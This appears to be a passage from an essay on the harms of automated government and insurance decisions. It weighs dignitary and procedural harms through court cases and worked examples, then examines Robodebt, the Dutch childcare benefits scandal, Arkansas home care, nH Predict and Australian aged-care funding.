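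Reuben Binns (2018), in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, quotes someone who objected to an automated loan refusal because the applicant "isn't the same person" as the earlier borrowers. That is true of every applicant and every method of choosing between them, which defeats the view that nobody may judge people by comparing them with others. The right to be an exception allows generalisations. It only forbids decision-makers to assume that a generalisation fits when a bad fit would do serious harm, and a human official can break that rule as easily as a program can.

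Lippert-Rasmussen's definition also allows generalisations, but the phrase "reasonably available" is a weak point. Beeghly imagines a bigot, raised in a closed sect, who has never had access to anything that contradicts his stereotypes. Under the definition, he may be treating the people he despises as individuals. Organisations can make a similar excuse. For example, a lender whose form has no box for rent records can say that Ray's record wasn't available. It would be better to count information as available if the lender could have collected it at a cost in proportion to what Ray stood to lose.

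Defenders of these systems instead propose adding data until the model catches the exceptions. Binns sees the appeal, since justice and accuracy would then be the same goal. But the necessary data may never exist, because a lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

People misjudge each other in different ways, so a CV that one employer dislikes may appeal to the next. But Cen and Raghavan point out that when many employers use the same program, it can pass over the same applicant every time. That mostly adds to her losses, but it also weakens the excuse that she can always try elsewhere.

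### Is dignity too vague, and are people any better?

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes dignity as a "debate stopper", a word people use to rule out certain justifications. Cen and Raghavan themselves call the idea too malleable to work on its own, since people have invoked it for free speech, same-sex marriage and abortion rights. People could also use it to argue against automating a decision, on behalf of a claimant nobody considered, or for automating it, on behalf of a claimant stuck in a six-month backlog.

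*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) divides dignitary harm into humiliation, instrumentalisation (treating someone as exchangeable and merely a means), and the rejection of a person's gift, which makes her superfluous and ignores what she has to contribute. An unread job application is a good example of a rejected gift. Susienka prefers to keep the concept broad for now, so that more of the relevant concerns stay in view. But even the three parts are too loose for an official who has to decide what a system may do. Cen and Raghavan ask how much a bad decision would harm the person, what information about her the rule uses, and how sure anyone can be. These questions can at least have wrong answers, and dignity can explain why they matter without having to settle individual cases.

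Human officials also demean people, and some enjoy it. A caseworker who sneers at a claimant injures her in a way that a program doesn't. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment might reasonably prefer an AI judge, and she wouldn't stop them from having one. The argument about consideration still holds, because it is about whether an organisation gave people the consideration it owed them, and a sneering caseworker hasn't considered the claimant either. So putting a person in charge doesn't solve the problem by itself, and software may harm someone less than a hostile local office would.

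### Neither discrimination nor hurt feelings

Discrimination law mostly protects people as members of groups, but the people a rule fails to fit do not divide neatly by demographic group. Ray may be the only exception on his street. *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse* discusses IMPACT, a system for evaluating schoolteachers in Washington, D.C. Its errors may have been spread evenly across teachers, so it wasn't obviously unfair. The chapter nevertheless argues that firing a teacher on the basis of a system she could not reasonably endorse wrongs her. Discrimination can also occur despite careful consideration, as when a manager reads a woman's application with great care and rejects it because she is a woman.

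In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had consulted a commercial risk score, whose method was a trade secret, before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis objected that the score used his gender, and that it infringed his right to an individualised sentence and to accurate information. Removing gender from the score would have resolved only the first objection. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected both, saying that gender made the score more accurate and that Loomis could have denied or explained the information that went into it. Cen and Raghavan reply that accuracy is an average, so it cannot show that the score suited Loomis. Katrina Geddes argues more broadly in *The Death of the Legal Subject* (2022) that prediction from whole populations is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

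Whether people feel humiliated is a poor guide to whether they have suffered dignitary harm. Hellman argues that Rosa Parks was not humiliated when she refused to move to the back of the bus, but that the city still demeaned her. Nelson Mandela kept his dignity in prison even though his jailers made black prisoners wear short trousers, the clothing of boys. Hellman also cites Rachel Bayefsky's observation that white Southerners complained of humiliation when they had to associate with black people as equals. Their feelings were real, but nobody had wronged them. Surveys of how people react to automated decisions therefore do not measure dignitary harm, though a widespread sense of insult is a good reason to look for it.

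## Procedural harm: losing the chance to be heard before the decision

Even if the decision had been reversed instantly, the Hales could have complained that nobody asked them about the £18,800 first. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether such a complaint matters on its own.

### What a hearing is for

On the instrumental view, a hearing is valuable only because it prevents mistakes. People usually know more about their own savings and illnesses than officials do, so officials who listen to them get more decisions right. On this view, once the council has corrected its mistake and compensated the Hales for the consequences, they have no complaint left about the past. They may still want the council to hear them next time, so that it doesn't make another mistake.

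On the intrinsic view, hearing people is also part of treating them properly. In the 1970s, the American legal philosopher Robert Summers argued that people should judge procedures by what he called process values, as well as by their tendency to produce good outcomes, which he called "good result efficacy". One process value was letting people take part in decisions about themselves. Jerry Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), urged American judges to work out which values a fair procedure serves, and suggested individual dignity as one possible value. A later correct outcome does not satisfy such values, because the person still took no part in the first decision.

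The intrinsic view also gives more people grounds for complaint. Suppose a council refuses a hundred people without hearing any of them, and ninety-five of the refusals are correct. An instrumentalist would say the council wronged five people, or none once it has corrected those five decisions. Someone who holds the intrinsic view may think the council wronged all hundred, and that the five reversals did nothing for the other ninety-five.

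### Stopping the money first

The U.S. Constitution forbids the state to take a person's property without due process of law. In the Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), twenty New Yorkers used this rule to challenge how their city stopped welfare payments. A caseworker first discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient. A supervisor then sent the recipient the reasons for stopping payments and allowed seven days for a written objection, and a more senior official reviewed the file. If that official agreed, the payments stopped immediately. The recipient could have a full hearing afterwards, and anyone who won it got all the withheld money back.

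That was already more than the Hales got, but the Court ruled that it was not enough. Welfare recipients had nothing else to live on while they waited, and having to search for food and rent made it harder for them to fight a case. New York therefore had to hear them in person before it stopped their payments. They had to be able to question witnesses and bring a lawyer if they wanted one, and an impartial official had to give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing. Written objections were not an adequate substitute, because many recipients could not write well and people writing letters can't adapt their arguments to the points the official thinks important.

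Justice William Brennan, who wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, cited the nation's commitment to "the dignity and well-being of all persons" as a reason for having welfare. But he wrote that the hearing had "one function only", which was to protect people from losing their benefits by mistake.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend the rule. George Eldridge, a disabled worker, had lost his benefit because a state agency concluded that he had recovered. The Court held that the government could stop paying first and hear him in person later. It reasoned that disability benefit did not depend on poverty, so he was less likely than a welfare recipient to be destitute, and that doctors' written reports settled most such cases. Because he would get full back payment if he won, the majority concluded that "his sole interest" was in receiving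 the money without a break.

That description left out much of what Eldridge stood to lose. The majority acknowledged that people in his position waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing. Brennan, now dissenting, pointed out that in the meantime creditors had taken the family's home and furniture, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. When deciding whether Eldridge could sue at all, the majority had accepted as at least plausible his claim that a mistake would harm him in ways back payment could not repair, but it gave this very little weight afterwards.

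The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Groups supporting Eldridge said 58.6% of the decisions people appealed after the internal review were reversed. The government's figure was 3.3%. To get it, the government left out the errors the internal review had caught and divided the rest by the number of people who had lost benefits, in effect assuming the agency was right about everyone who never appealed. The U.S. Supreme Court thought neither figure was decisive.

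The agency in *Mathews* sent Eldridge its tentative conclusion before it acted, and he wrote back to dispute it, although the case is usually cited for the idea that the state can act first and pay later. The agency's procedure also gave claimants a summary of the evidence and let a representative see the whole file. The Hales got none of this. If their council had followed the procedure that the Court approved in 1976, somebody would probably have noticed in early November that the same account number was on two lines.

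### The three factors with numbers

American courts still weigh three factors from *Mathews* to decide whether the government must add a safeguard, such as an earlier hearing. The first is what the person stands to lose. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, along with how much the safeguard would reduce that risk. Courts weigh these against the third, the government's interest, which includes the money and work the safeguard would require.

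The Court did its weighing in words, without arithmetic. English courts do not use the test, and the Hales were applying for a benefit rather than losing one. Invented figures for their council can still show what the result depends on. Suppose the program refuses 1,000 claims a year, 40 of them wrongly. If an officer phoned all 1,000 claimants before the refusals went out, at £30 a call, the calls would cost £30,000 a year and catch 30 of the 40 mistakes.

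We can begin by counting only money and assuming that everyone the council wrongly refuses eventually wins a back payment. Each of the 30 people a call would have helped still loses about £940, as the Hales did in interest and on their car. The calls would save claimants £28,200 (30 × £940), which is less than the calls cost, so on money alone the council may refuse first and correct later.

This result depends heavily on everyone appealing. If only one in ten does, 3 of the 30 lose £940 each and the other 27 lose a year's benefit of £6,240 each, for a total of £171,300. The calls are then clearly worth their cost, even without counting any harm to dignity.

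If everyone appeals, as assumed earlier, the calls fall £1,800 short of paying for themselves, but that calculation leaves out the injury of not being heard. This injury affects more people than the 30. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 had something relevant to tell the council, although for most of them it would not have changed the outcome. The calls then become worthwhile if being heard is worth more than £9 to each of those 200 people. If a call cost £60, being heard would have to be worth more than £159 to each of them.

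Nobody knows whether being heard is worth £9 or £159. Mashaw objected that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the question of value. This matters here because the calculation can't be done until somebody decides what being heard is worth, which is the very thing in dispute. Frank Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, adds that courts using the test have often ignored what shortened procedures do to claimants' dignity. Anyone who puts a price on dignity may also be misunderstanding it. But a council with a fixed budget still has to decide whether to fund the calls, even if it refuses to name a price. If it decides against them, it has in effect treated being heard as worth less than £9.

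### A hearing that changes nothing

Michael Osborn, an English prisoner, won his case about a missing hearing even though a hearing had not led to his release. He was one of three prisoners in the UK Supreme Court's *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013). He was released early under conditions (on licence) in February 2009, and the Ministry of Justice recalled him the same day after he reached his hostel twenty minutes late. He said that the prison had let him out late and that the hostel manager had given him an extra half hour.

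A member of the Parole Board, which decides on prisoners' release, read Osborn's file and kept him in prison, apparently without considering his written statement. Another member refused him a hearing because the disputed facts were "not central". The Court of Appeal agreed that the outcome did not depend on them. Osborn got a hearing in November 2010, and the board again refused to release him. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that the board should have granted the hearing it had first refused him.

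Lord Reed, who gave the judgment, accepted that hearing people tends to produce better decisions. *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law*, a commentary on the case from Administrative Law Matters, highlights his further reason, that fair procedures respect the dignity of the person subject to them. He thought that someone with no say in a decision about himself was likely to feel a "sense of injustice". The Parole Board's *Practice Guidance for referring cases to Oral Hearings* (2013) then told members that they could no longer refuse a hearing merely to save time, trouble or expense, or because it was unlikely to make a difference. It also repeated Lord Reed's limit on the duty, that the prisoner must have something useful to contribute.

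A hearing can be valuable even when officials predict that it will make no difference. They base that prediction on the file, which is often what the person wants to dispute. The officer who confirmed the Hales' refusal in January would probably have said that there was no point in talking to Margaret. A hearing can also matter beyond the immediate decision. What a board member writes about a prisoner's attitude can affect his treatment in prison and his later reviews, so Osborn had reason to challenge it even if he was not going to be released.

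Those replies are instrumental, and they would fail if an official somehow knew for certain that a hearing would change nothing. But few prisoners would value a hearing from an official who had told them this beforehand. Voice, the chance to put one's case to the decision-maker, seems to need a decision-maker who might still change their mind. So the intrinsic view is plausible only in a modest form, on which a real chance to influence the decision is valuable in itself. Someone denied that chance has a complaint about the procedure even if she would have lost, while someone who had it and lost does not.

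On this version, if the Hales really had £18,800, they could have claimed nothing more than a letter that stated the figure and asked whether it was right. As with dignitary harm, the injury doesn't depend on hurt feelings. If it did, the council could remove it by writing kinder refusals.

### What software changes

A hearing is of little use to someone who doesn't know what she has to answer. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron 2021) describes the US government's No-Fly List, which matched names so crudely that it flagged toddlers and military veterans. The government would not tell people whether they were on the list or explain its decisions. In *Case 1* (2026), Zußner and Wang and lawyers from other countries consider a hypothetical restaurant owner who applies for a €5,000 pandemic bonus. An online platform blocks her application without telling her which condition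 she failed. Leonardo Parona, who covers EU law, concludes that this would breach both her right to be heard and the duty to give reasons. Even a true reason can be too general to answer. The Hales' notice gave "savings above the limit" as the reason, but Margaret needed the list of accounts to respond.

Sometimes the officials don't know the rule themselves. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), as summarised by Calo and Citron, examined how programmers make mistakes when they turn benefits law into code, and how each mistake in effect creates a new rule that no legislature passed. Colorado's system contained more than 900 rules that never went through the public consultation American agencies normally have to hold. It ended the health cover of breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised, and it refused food stamps to people with drug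 convictions, against Colorado law. Such systems often kept no record of how they had reached an outcome, and people reviewing the outcome tended to trust the computer.

At a hearing about an automated decision, a claimant could prove every fact in her favour and still lose because of a rule that nobody in the room knew existed. In a lawsuit over home care in Arkansas, officials admitted that they did not know how their own software worked. They and their contractors also admitted that they had missed the errors the claimants found, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to find them.

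Citron calls the procedures that would correct this problem "technological due process." Pasquale describes its core as an examination of the algorithm and its data, with something like a right to an explanation. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who are generally optimistic about automated agencies, concede that such a proceeding is probably the only meaningful way to find errors.

How well this would work depends on the software. Parona points out that when a program applies fixed rules, a court can reconstruct afterwards which requirement the applicant failed, so it could check whether the restaurant owner qualified and perhaps order the payment. The Hales' tribunal did much the same with two lines of bank data. A claimant has much less to work with when the decision comes from a model that learned its weights from past cases. If the model cuts a woman's hours of care, she can dispute the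 answers that the nurse entered, but she doesn't know whether to talk about her stairs or her medication, and the official across the table can't tell her. The Court in *Goldberg* wanted to spare people from having to argue like this, without any idea which points matter.

Software can also make a hearing more valuable. A clerk's mistake affects one claim, but the program at the Hales' council presumably counts every couple's joint account twice. An official who traces the £18,800 to its source can help all of those couples, if the council then corrects the program and reopens the old cases. The calculations above leave out this benefit.

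Calo and Citron think that restoring people's hearings would not be enough. On the usual American account, legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can adapt to circumstances. An agency that runs its programmes on software it can't explain has given up much of both, which Calo and Citron argue weakens the case for its having that power. If they are right, restoring one claimant's benefit leaves a broader harm unrepaired, because the agency still can't explain how it decides everyone else's.

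The argument is strongest where the law leaves a matter to professional judgment, as it does with care needs. It hardly applies to the £16,000 limit, because a council needs no special expertise to compare two numbers. Calo and Citron want agencies to keep using software but to choose tools that add to what officials can do.

### Cost and delay

Hearings use money that could go to claimants. The majority in *Mathews* observed that the cost might "come out of the pockets of the deserving". Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, objected that the state would have to keep paying people it believed ineligible, many of whom could never repay it. He also predicted that governments would protect themselves by investigating new applicants so thoroughly that many people in need would never receive anything.

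This is a serious objection to formal hearings. If a hearing in person cost £600, hearing all 1,000 people whom the Hales' council refuses in a year would cost as much as paying 96 couples like them. But a phone call to the Hales would have been cheap, and their file contained two different figures for their savings. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 refusals involve records that conflict in this way, including the 30 mistakes that phone calls would catch. Calling only those 60 people would cost £1,800 and save claimants the same £28,200. In 1970 the U.S. Supreme Court also expected hearings to be informal, and it did not require a complete record or a full written opinion.

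A government could instead share the savings with people who agree to go without. Pasquale imagines a disability scheme that pays an extra $20 a month to anyone who lets a machine-learning program search their social media for signs that they can work, and end their benefits with no appeal. On the instrumental view, this could be a fair bargain if the money made up for the extra mistakes. The intrinsic view doesn't clearly rule it out either, since people can sell their right to a proper decision. Pasquale thinks courts should refuse to enforce such deals, even if they leave people better off by some measures, because the state should not tempt vulnerable people to give up basic rights. That reply is persuasive for someone who needs the $20, but it is a weaker reason to stop Margaret from accepting £50,000.

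Even for people who reach a tribunal, it matters whether they are heard before or after the decision. Margaret's full hearing came later, but the tribunal was independent and got the answer right, which a hurried phone call beforehand might not have done. Before the decision, though, she would have been answering a question about her savings, whereas afterwards she had to attack a conclusion that one official had reached and another had confirmed. The Parole Board admitted that its members had often treated a prisoner's request for a hearing as a challenge to the decision made on paper. Lord Reed told the Board that the prisoner did not have to show that the decision was wrong, or even that it might have been.

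The objection succeeds where the decision has no effect until the full hearing is over. The Court noted in *Goldberg* that a state that kept paying until the full hearing was over would not need to hold an earlier one. A council deciding a new claim has no payments to continue, but it can tell claimants what it is about to decide. On 11 November the Hales' council could have written that it had found two accounts of £9,400 and would refuse the claim in a fortnight unless this was wrong.

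## Benefits and care: what remained after the decisions were reversed

In 2021 a south London council wrongly stopped the Housing Benefit of a mother of three, whom the campaign group Big Brother Watch calls Maya in *Computer says no* (2025). She fell about £20,000 behind with the rent, and the council tried to evict her before it admitted the mistake and paid her £19,281.06. Her lawyers believe the mistake was caused by an algorithm that picks out claims for fraud checks. The payment almost cleared the arrears, but she had spent three years fighting to keep her benefit and then her home.

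Public inquiries and courts have documented larger cases in much more detail. In the five below, at least some of the decisions were eventually reversed, so what people got back can be compared with what they had lost.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010. Recipients of Australian benefits report their earnings each fortnight, and their payments depend on those earnings. The software divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight. If this average was higher than the reported earnings, the software raised a debt, as the Australian Computer Society (ACS) explains.

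Suppose Dan has no work for ten fortnights and receives a $550 benefit in each. He then stops claiming and spends the other sixteen fortnights of the year in a job that pays $1,300 a fortnight. He reports all of this correctly. His income for the year is $20,800, which the program divides by 26 to get $800. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (the real income test had more steps), someone earning $800 should get $350 less than Dan did. The program calculates that the government overpaid him by $350 in each of the ten fortnights and bills him for $3,500, although he owes nothing.

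The average would have been right if Dan had earned $800 every fortnight that year. But people with steady wages seldom move on and off benefits, so the method was poorly suited to the people the government used it on. To dispute the bill, Dan would have had to produce payslips, perhaps five years old, from an employer that might no longer exist.

According to ACS, 526,000 people received debt notices. The unlawful debts totalled A$1.73 billion and affected more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Some of them took out loans, used credit cards or emptied their pension savings to pay.

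A tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the Robodebt scheme was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the government kept billing everyone else by the same method. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, the government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 and cut all the averaged debts to zero in 2020.

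In November 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to repay $751 million and add $112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. Spread evenly over 381,000 people, the interest was less than $300 each. It compensated them for being without the money, but not for the loans or the fear. The Royal Commission then heard that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal. This new evidence convinced the claimants that the settlement was unfair, and in 2024 their lawyers returned to court to have it set aside (Federal Court of Australia, 2025).

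The court approved another $475 million on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for it, an average of $3,800 each. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Anyone who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, which for a debt raised in 2016 is twelve years. Benefit recipients don't have to report the payment as income, but they must report the larger bank balance, which can affect their benefits.

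The Royal Commission found that the debts contributed to the suicides of two young men, and it was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". It also called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and found that the scheme had made many people feel like criminals (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). A refund does little about that. Dan would get his $3,500 back, but for several years his government would have treated his truthful reports as false, with no evidence except a division by 26.

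### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch tax authority has paid parents an allowance towards childcare. It held parents responsible for the accuracy of their claims, even when a nursery or childminder did the paperwork. After a series of welfare fraud scandals, parliament tightened the law in 2013 and 2014. Officials then treated even small administrative mistakes as proof of fraud and gave parents no chance to defend themselves, according to *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the report of the independent Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, led by Mariëtte Hamer.

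The tax authority used a risk model to choose which claims to treat as suspect. Claims with low scores passed automatically, and officials examined those with high scores, usually without knowing why the model had picked them. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality as an indicator in the model was unlawful and discriminatory.

The clawback was all or nothing. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 in a year. She receives €10,800 in benefit and has to pay the other €1,200 herself, but can prove that she paid only €1,000 of it. A proportionate rule would reclaim €180, the benefit paid on the unproven €200. The tax authority reclaimed the whole €10,800. If it also decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, it would generally refuse her a payment plan. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted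 the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so a parent could have a proper hearing before independent judges and still have to repay the full benefit.

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims, according to its answers to parliament, copied on berthub.eu. Of almost 60,000 children of victims whom the statistics office checked, the authorities took 1,675 into care between 2015 and 2021, and 555 were still in care at the end of 2021. The figures on children come from a government letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official publications site.

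It is hard to tell how many of those children were taken into care because of the clawbacks. The Hamer commission concluded that in nearly all the families it spoke to, the scandal had done enough damage to lead to a child's removal. Debt led to stress, lost jobs and fights between parents, and social workers often did not properly analyse where the trouble had started. But the commission had no comparison group. A statistical study, also on Officiële Bekendmakingen, found that victims' families often came under child protection, but found no evidence that becoming a victim made this more likely. It could include only victims whose files the recovery office had fully assessed, and it might have missed an increase in a small share of families. The interviews are good evidence that the clawbacks led to some removals, but nobody knows whether there were fifty or a thousand.

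The government told parliament, the Staten-Generaal, in February 2026 that every parent now has the result of an assessment, and that recognised victims received at least €30,000 and on average €40,400. About 60% received exactly the minimum, according to its answers to the senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole recovery. Parents who lost more than they received can apply for extra damages, and the government wants to make all of them an offer by the end of 2027. The foundation that handles most of these claims settles about 300 a month and would have to settle at least 675 to meet that deadline, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

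Parents can also list their damage on a government website and may get an offer within a month. The foundation takes three times as long, yet four in five parents choose it. Parents tell the foundation their story and it works out a sum from that, so people who were never heard may want to be heard even when it delays the money. Parents may also choose the foundation because the website is newer. The government wrote to parliament about the website's opening only in November 2025, according to the Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a record of parliamentary questions.

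The families spoke to the Hamer commission mostly about time and reputation. One parent remarked that debts can always be repaid sooner or later, then said, "I have lost the time with my son." A young person said that a million euros wouldn't solve it. Another, whom officials had described as a problem child, wanted that corrected. Cancelling the parents' debt does not correct the description, because it is part of a separate decision in which another authority relied on the consequences of the debt decision.

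The benefit decision was not about the children, so a reversal addressed to their parents left them out. The commission therefore asked for separate recognition for children who had been in care. A court in The Hague went further in a case brought by the children of one victim, holding the state liable for the damage they had suffered. On 3 December 2026, eight days after the ruling was published, the MPs Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

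### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help a disabled person on Medicaid needed at home. The state then replaced their judgment with an algorithm. A nurse still asked the questions, but the software used about 60 of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

Colin Lecher reported for The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed and use the toilet, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. He also reported that an error in how the software handled cerebral palsy miscalculated the hours of hundreds of people, mostly lowering them. In another case, an assessor recorded no foot problems for a man who had lost his foot. Some recipients gained hours under the new system, but those who sued in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* said they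 had lost an average of 43% of their hours.

In 2017 a judge ordered the state to stop using the algorithm on the people who had sued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order that November. The court rejected the state's argument, one of several, that they had not shown the kind of injury that justifies an urgent order. People had gone without food and baths, sat in soiled clothes, and missed being turned in bed to prevent sores. In May 2018 the trial judge barred the algorithm altogether because the state had adopted it without properly notifying the public of the changes.

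Suppose the state cuts a woman's care from 56 hours a week to 32, then restores it after twenty weeks. She has missed 480 hours of care, and extra hours later can't make up for them. She doesn't need twenty weeks of missed baths, and a carer who turns her twice as often in June does nothing for the sore she got in March. She normally doesn't get the money either, because Medicaid pays carers only for the hours they work. At $18 an hour, the state has saved $8,640 through its own mistake.

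Some disabled people who lose care have relatives who can provide it instead. Those relatives then bear part of the loss, since they may give up paid work to do so. Disabled people with no relatives nearby go without the care.

### Medicare Advantage and nH Predict

The lawsuit over nH Predict concerns the weeks of nursing and therapy that older Americans need after a hospital stay. The program comes from a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. It compares a patient with records of about six million earlier patients and predicts how long she will need to stay in a nursing home.

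Families sued UnitedHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. According to their complaint, the company expected its staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length its program predicted, and it stopped paying when that time was up even if the patient's doctors disagreed. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. After UnitedHealth stopped paying for his therapy, his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year, until he died. UnitedHealth says the program only helps to plan care, and that staff decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria.

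In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue their claim that the company broke its contract, because its policy documents promised that clinicians would make the decisions. He also excused them from finishing Medicare's appeals process first. He ruled only on which claims could proceed, not on how the company had used the program.

The complaint's best-known figure is that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed, but according to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, about 20 would be appealed and 18 reversed. The other 9,982 would stand, and the 18 reversals are weak evidence about the rest. KFF's national figures for 2024 are less extreme, with patients or doctors appealing about one denial in nine and winning four in five of those appeals.

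A 2024 US Senate investigation provides better evidence that the software mattered. It found that UnitedHealth's rate of refusing care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. Some of those refusals may have been right, but a change at the insurer is more likely than a change in its patients to explain why the rate doubled in two years.

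A successful appeal does most for patients who could afford to stay in care. The Lokkens could pay, so a refund with interest would restore most of what they spent. A patient who couldn't pay would have gone home early. If she wins her appeal two months later, the insurer has no bill to refund, and the weeks in which therapy might have helped her walk again have passed. Some states have since passed laws that allow only clinicians to deny care, but such a law would help her only if the clinician reviewed her case before she went home.

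### Aged care in Australia

On 1 November 2025, a little more than two years after the Royal Commission reported on Robodebt, Australia began using an algorithm to set funding for older people's home care. Under the Support at Home programme, an assessor goes through a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool, and software turns the answers into a funding level that the assessor can't change. About a quarter of assessments happen by phone (Weisenberger, 2026, *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*).

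The aged care researcher Kathy Eagar told a Senate inquiry in August 2026 that only about a fifth of the questionnaire's 622 questions affect the result. In her example, two people with otherwise identical needs have scores one point apart, and one gets about $41,000 while the other gets $80,000. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the tool also combines eleven existing tests, each with its own errors. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all eleven would be right for only 57% of people (0.95 to the power of 11). That overstates the problem, since a mistake on one test won't always change the funding level.

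The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found in his report of 26 October 2026 that the department had run the system unreasonably, because assessors had to leave a result in place even when they thought it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He concluded that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee then asked for a change in the law to let assessors override the tool. The government defends the tool as consistent, because assessors differ and an algorithm treats everyone alike. Consistency is a real advantage, and human assessment had been slow, with about 113,150 people waiting in October 2025, according to ANAO, the national audit office. For now the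 government plans only a review for exceptional circumstances, from January 2027.

Since the programme began, 834 people have formally challenged their funding, and 13% of the completed reviews changed the result, Weisenberger reports. By comparison, claimants win 60% of British tribunal hearings. The lower rate here more likely reflects the limits of the reviews than the accuracy of the algorithm. A reviewer who feeds the same answers into the same software will get the same funding level, so a review can catch an answer that somebody typed in wrongly, but not a correct set of answers that leads to a senseless result.

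The people waiting for a better result are old, and their health is often getting worse. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Paul Scarr raised the case of somebody with motor neurone disease who was seeking more support. Half of the people with that disease die within about three years of diagnosis. A six-month review would take up a sixth of that time, and by the time the person received the level of help that was right when she applied, she would need more.

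### Sorting what was left

Most of the lasting damage in these cases built up while a wrong decision was in force. If the Australian government had withdrawn Dan's bill on the afternoon he received it, he would not have borrowed to pay it. Instant reversal would also have kept Dobbs's carers coming, and would probably have kept some Dutch children at home. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter can explain all of this, and would conclude that the authorities should above all have corrected their mistakes faster. That conclusion is correct but incomplete. The deaths, the children's years in care and the untreated patients are by far the worst harms in this record.

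False accusation is different because an apology, even hours later, does not undo the accusation. The accused person can still object to how lightly the authority made it. The objection has more force in the Netherlands, where the authority suspected some parents partly because of their nationality. On Hellman's account, this demeaned them even if officials cleared them within the hour, because a state that treats foreign nationality as a sign of dishonesty expresses that foreign nationals deserve less trust. This is the clearest dignitary harm in the five cases. It also affected parents who lost no money, because the model also scored parents of foreign nationality whom it did not flag.

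The clearest procedural harm is in the Australian aged care system. An older woman can talk to a courteous assessor for two hours and describe everything that matters, but the assessor can't act on any of it. She has no voice in the decision, because that requires a listener who might change the outcome. She would still have grounds for complaint if the result were generous, although few people in that position would complain. Procedural failings also increased the other losses. Dan could have ended his case in a week if the burden of proof had been on the government, and the Dutch parents could at least have explained a missing receipt.

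### Bad rules and bad software

Automation is blamed for all five cases, but it is only partly responsible for some of them. A clerk can divide by 26 on paper. The Royal Commission called averaging "patently unreliable" as a method when there was no other evidence, according to the preface that appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and it would have been just as unreliable by hand. The software spread the error to more people and removed the official who might have seen from Dan's fortnightly reports that he had been out of work. Government lawyers had doubts about the method early on, so ministers and officials are responsible for the error itself.

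In the Netherlands the software mattered less. Parliament wrote the fraud laws, the tax authority chose the all-or-nothing reading, and the judges accepted it for years. In 2014 investigators stopped the allowances of around 300 families, without needing a risk model, because the families used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. Removing nationality from the model would have made an important difference to which parents the authority ruined, but the authority would still have ruined parents over €200. Putting a human in charge of each case would not have helped, because humans were already making the decisions.

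Arkansas's problems came from both a policy choice and a software error. The state chose how many hours of care each group should get, a funding decision that someone has to make under any system. The mishandling of cerebral palsy was a programming mistake that neither the officials nor the nurses could see. In Michigan, software issued thousands of false findings of unemployment fraud, which is even closer to a failure of automation alone.

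In aged care, the cause is the government's deliberate choice to remove assessors' power to override the software's result, which Open Forum reports it made against expert advice. The software would work equally well with that power restored. Some inconsistency would return, because assessors would differ over when to override the result, and the government would have to decide whether that is worse than knowingly giving a dying person the wrong level of care.

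## Credit and hiring: refusals that are seldom reversed

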